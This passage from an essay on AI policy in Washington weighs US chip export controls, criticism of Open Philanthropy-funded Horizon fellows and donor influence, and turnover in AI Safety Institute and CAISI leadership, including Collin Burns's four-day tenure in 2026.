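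On the evidence so far, the controls probably slowed China's access to computing power and worsened the rivalry. It's much harder to say which effect matters more for AI safety. The arms-race criticism applies more to the security framing in general than to this policy, because Trump had started the chip dispute before anyone from CSET reached the White House.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a consequence of the controls that their supporters may not have wanted. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the decision chaotic. Officials had spent years learning to treat computing power as a strategic good, and they could easily treat models the same way.

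### Did donors gain too much influence?

The donor criticism became prominent in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying AI fellows through Horizon. Current and former fellows had worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biological risks.

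Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote a White House document on AI and civil rights, feared that Congress would act on AI only once and then lose interest, in which case a law about extinction might take the place of one about discrimination.

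Others worried about where the money came from. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million. Some people in the network favored requiring a license to build advanced AI, which could keep out smaller competitors. Alstott, by then at RAND, had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers and asked them to keep it off the public internet. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders had an interest. Former congressman David Skaggs thought that channeling the money through Horizon hid its source, and compared this to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a friendly foundation.

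Open Philanthropy replied that its 2017 grant to OpenAI was for safety work and came with no shares, and that strict rules would fall hardest on the largest companies. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said Horizon didn't choose fellows for their views on long-term risk, tell them what policies to pursue or send them to particular offices in Congress. RAND and CSET said donors had no control over their findings, and RAND explained that Alstott's proposal had been confidential because it wasn't finished. Horizon and Open Philanthropy noted that other groups, including AAAS, pay for fellows.

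The reply about screening is only partly satisfying. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect a particular worldview. A program can attract like-minded people without rejecting anyone for disagreeing. That isn't sinister, but it makes the comparison with AAAS, which didn't set up its fellowships mainly to deal with AI and biological risks, less exact.

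The claim that the network was protecting AI companies is weaker. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, and Biden's order that October required reports, not licenses. It seems more likely that Moskovitz's worry about AI led him to invest in Anthropic and fund fellows than that his investment caused the worry. But even a sincere funder can have a conflict of interest, so Skaggs was right to ask for full disclosure.

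Private money for government staff wasn't new either. Winters (2022) described in *Playing Both Sides* how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had indirectly paid some OSTP staff. A 1970 law lets nonprofits lend people to the government and cover their salaries. Zwetsloot said he hoped such fellowships would become unnecessary once agencies had enough experts. Until then, an office that refuses privately funded fellows may have to get its technical advice from company lobbyists, who have a more obvious interest in the result.

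Republicans took up the criticism in 2024, when Cruz wrote that funders might be using AI fellows to shape policy for their own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET while they were in government, but cautioned that such ties don't prove that CSET or its donors dictated their views. Open Philanthropy could affect policy without instructing anyone, by deciding which researchers had the time and salary to write proposals that were ready for a new administration in 2021.

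### Appointments since 2025

A reputation for worrying about AI could draw criticism even under Biden. In 2024 The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* objected to the choice of Paul Christiano for the AI Safety Institute because he had estimated about a 50 percent chance of catastrophe once AI reached human level. Christiano, who had invented a widely used method for training models, still got the job.

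The clearest case since 2025 involved ties to a company rather than to effective altruism. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. Burns started on a Monday, and the White House forced Burns out that Thursday because of the connection with Anthropic, which was in a long dispute with the administration. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays this account from anonymous sources who spoke to the Washington Post. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official said only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction".

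The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the administration didn't disclose why, according to NDTV. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then ran CAISI temporarily. Fall got the job because the administration trusted his background, but his appointment didn't give the center stable leadership.

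Conservative journalists have continued to examine Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* says that its links to effective altruism "run deep". It also acknowledges that effective altruists and national security hawks often agree about export controls, which may be why some of these specialists can still find allies among Republicans. The article doesn't establish how many people have lost a job over the association, and a candidate whom an official quietly drops from a list may never learn why.

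People without ties to effective altruism have also lost jobs. In April 2025, after meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer, Trump fired David Feith, whom he had appointed only months earlier to lead technology policy at the NSC.

Burns's removal is still a warning about 80,000 Hours' advice to start at an AI company and move into government later. Burns lost a senior post under this administration within a week because of experience at Anthropic. A different president might count that experience in a candidate's favor, and Anthropic's decision to sign the September 2026 accord may have improved relations. But someone choosing a first job at an AI company now has to consider which administrations will hold it against them, as people joining a campaign have long had to do.
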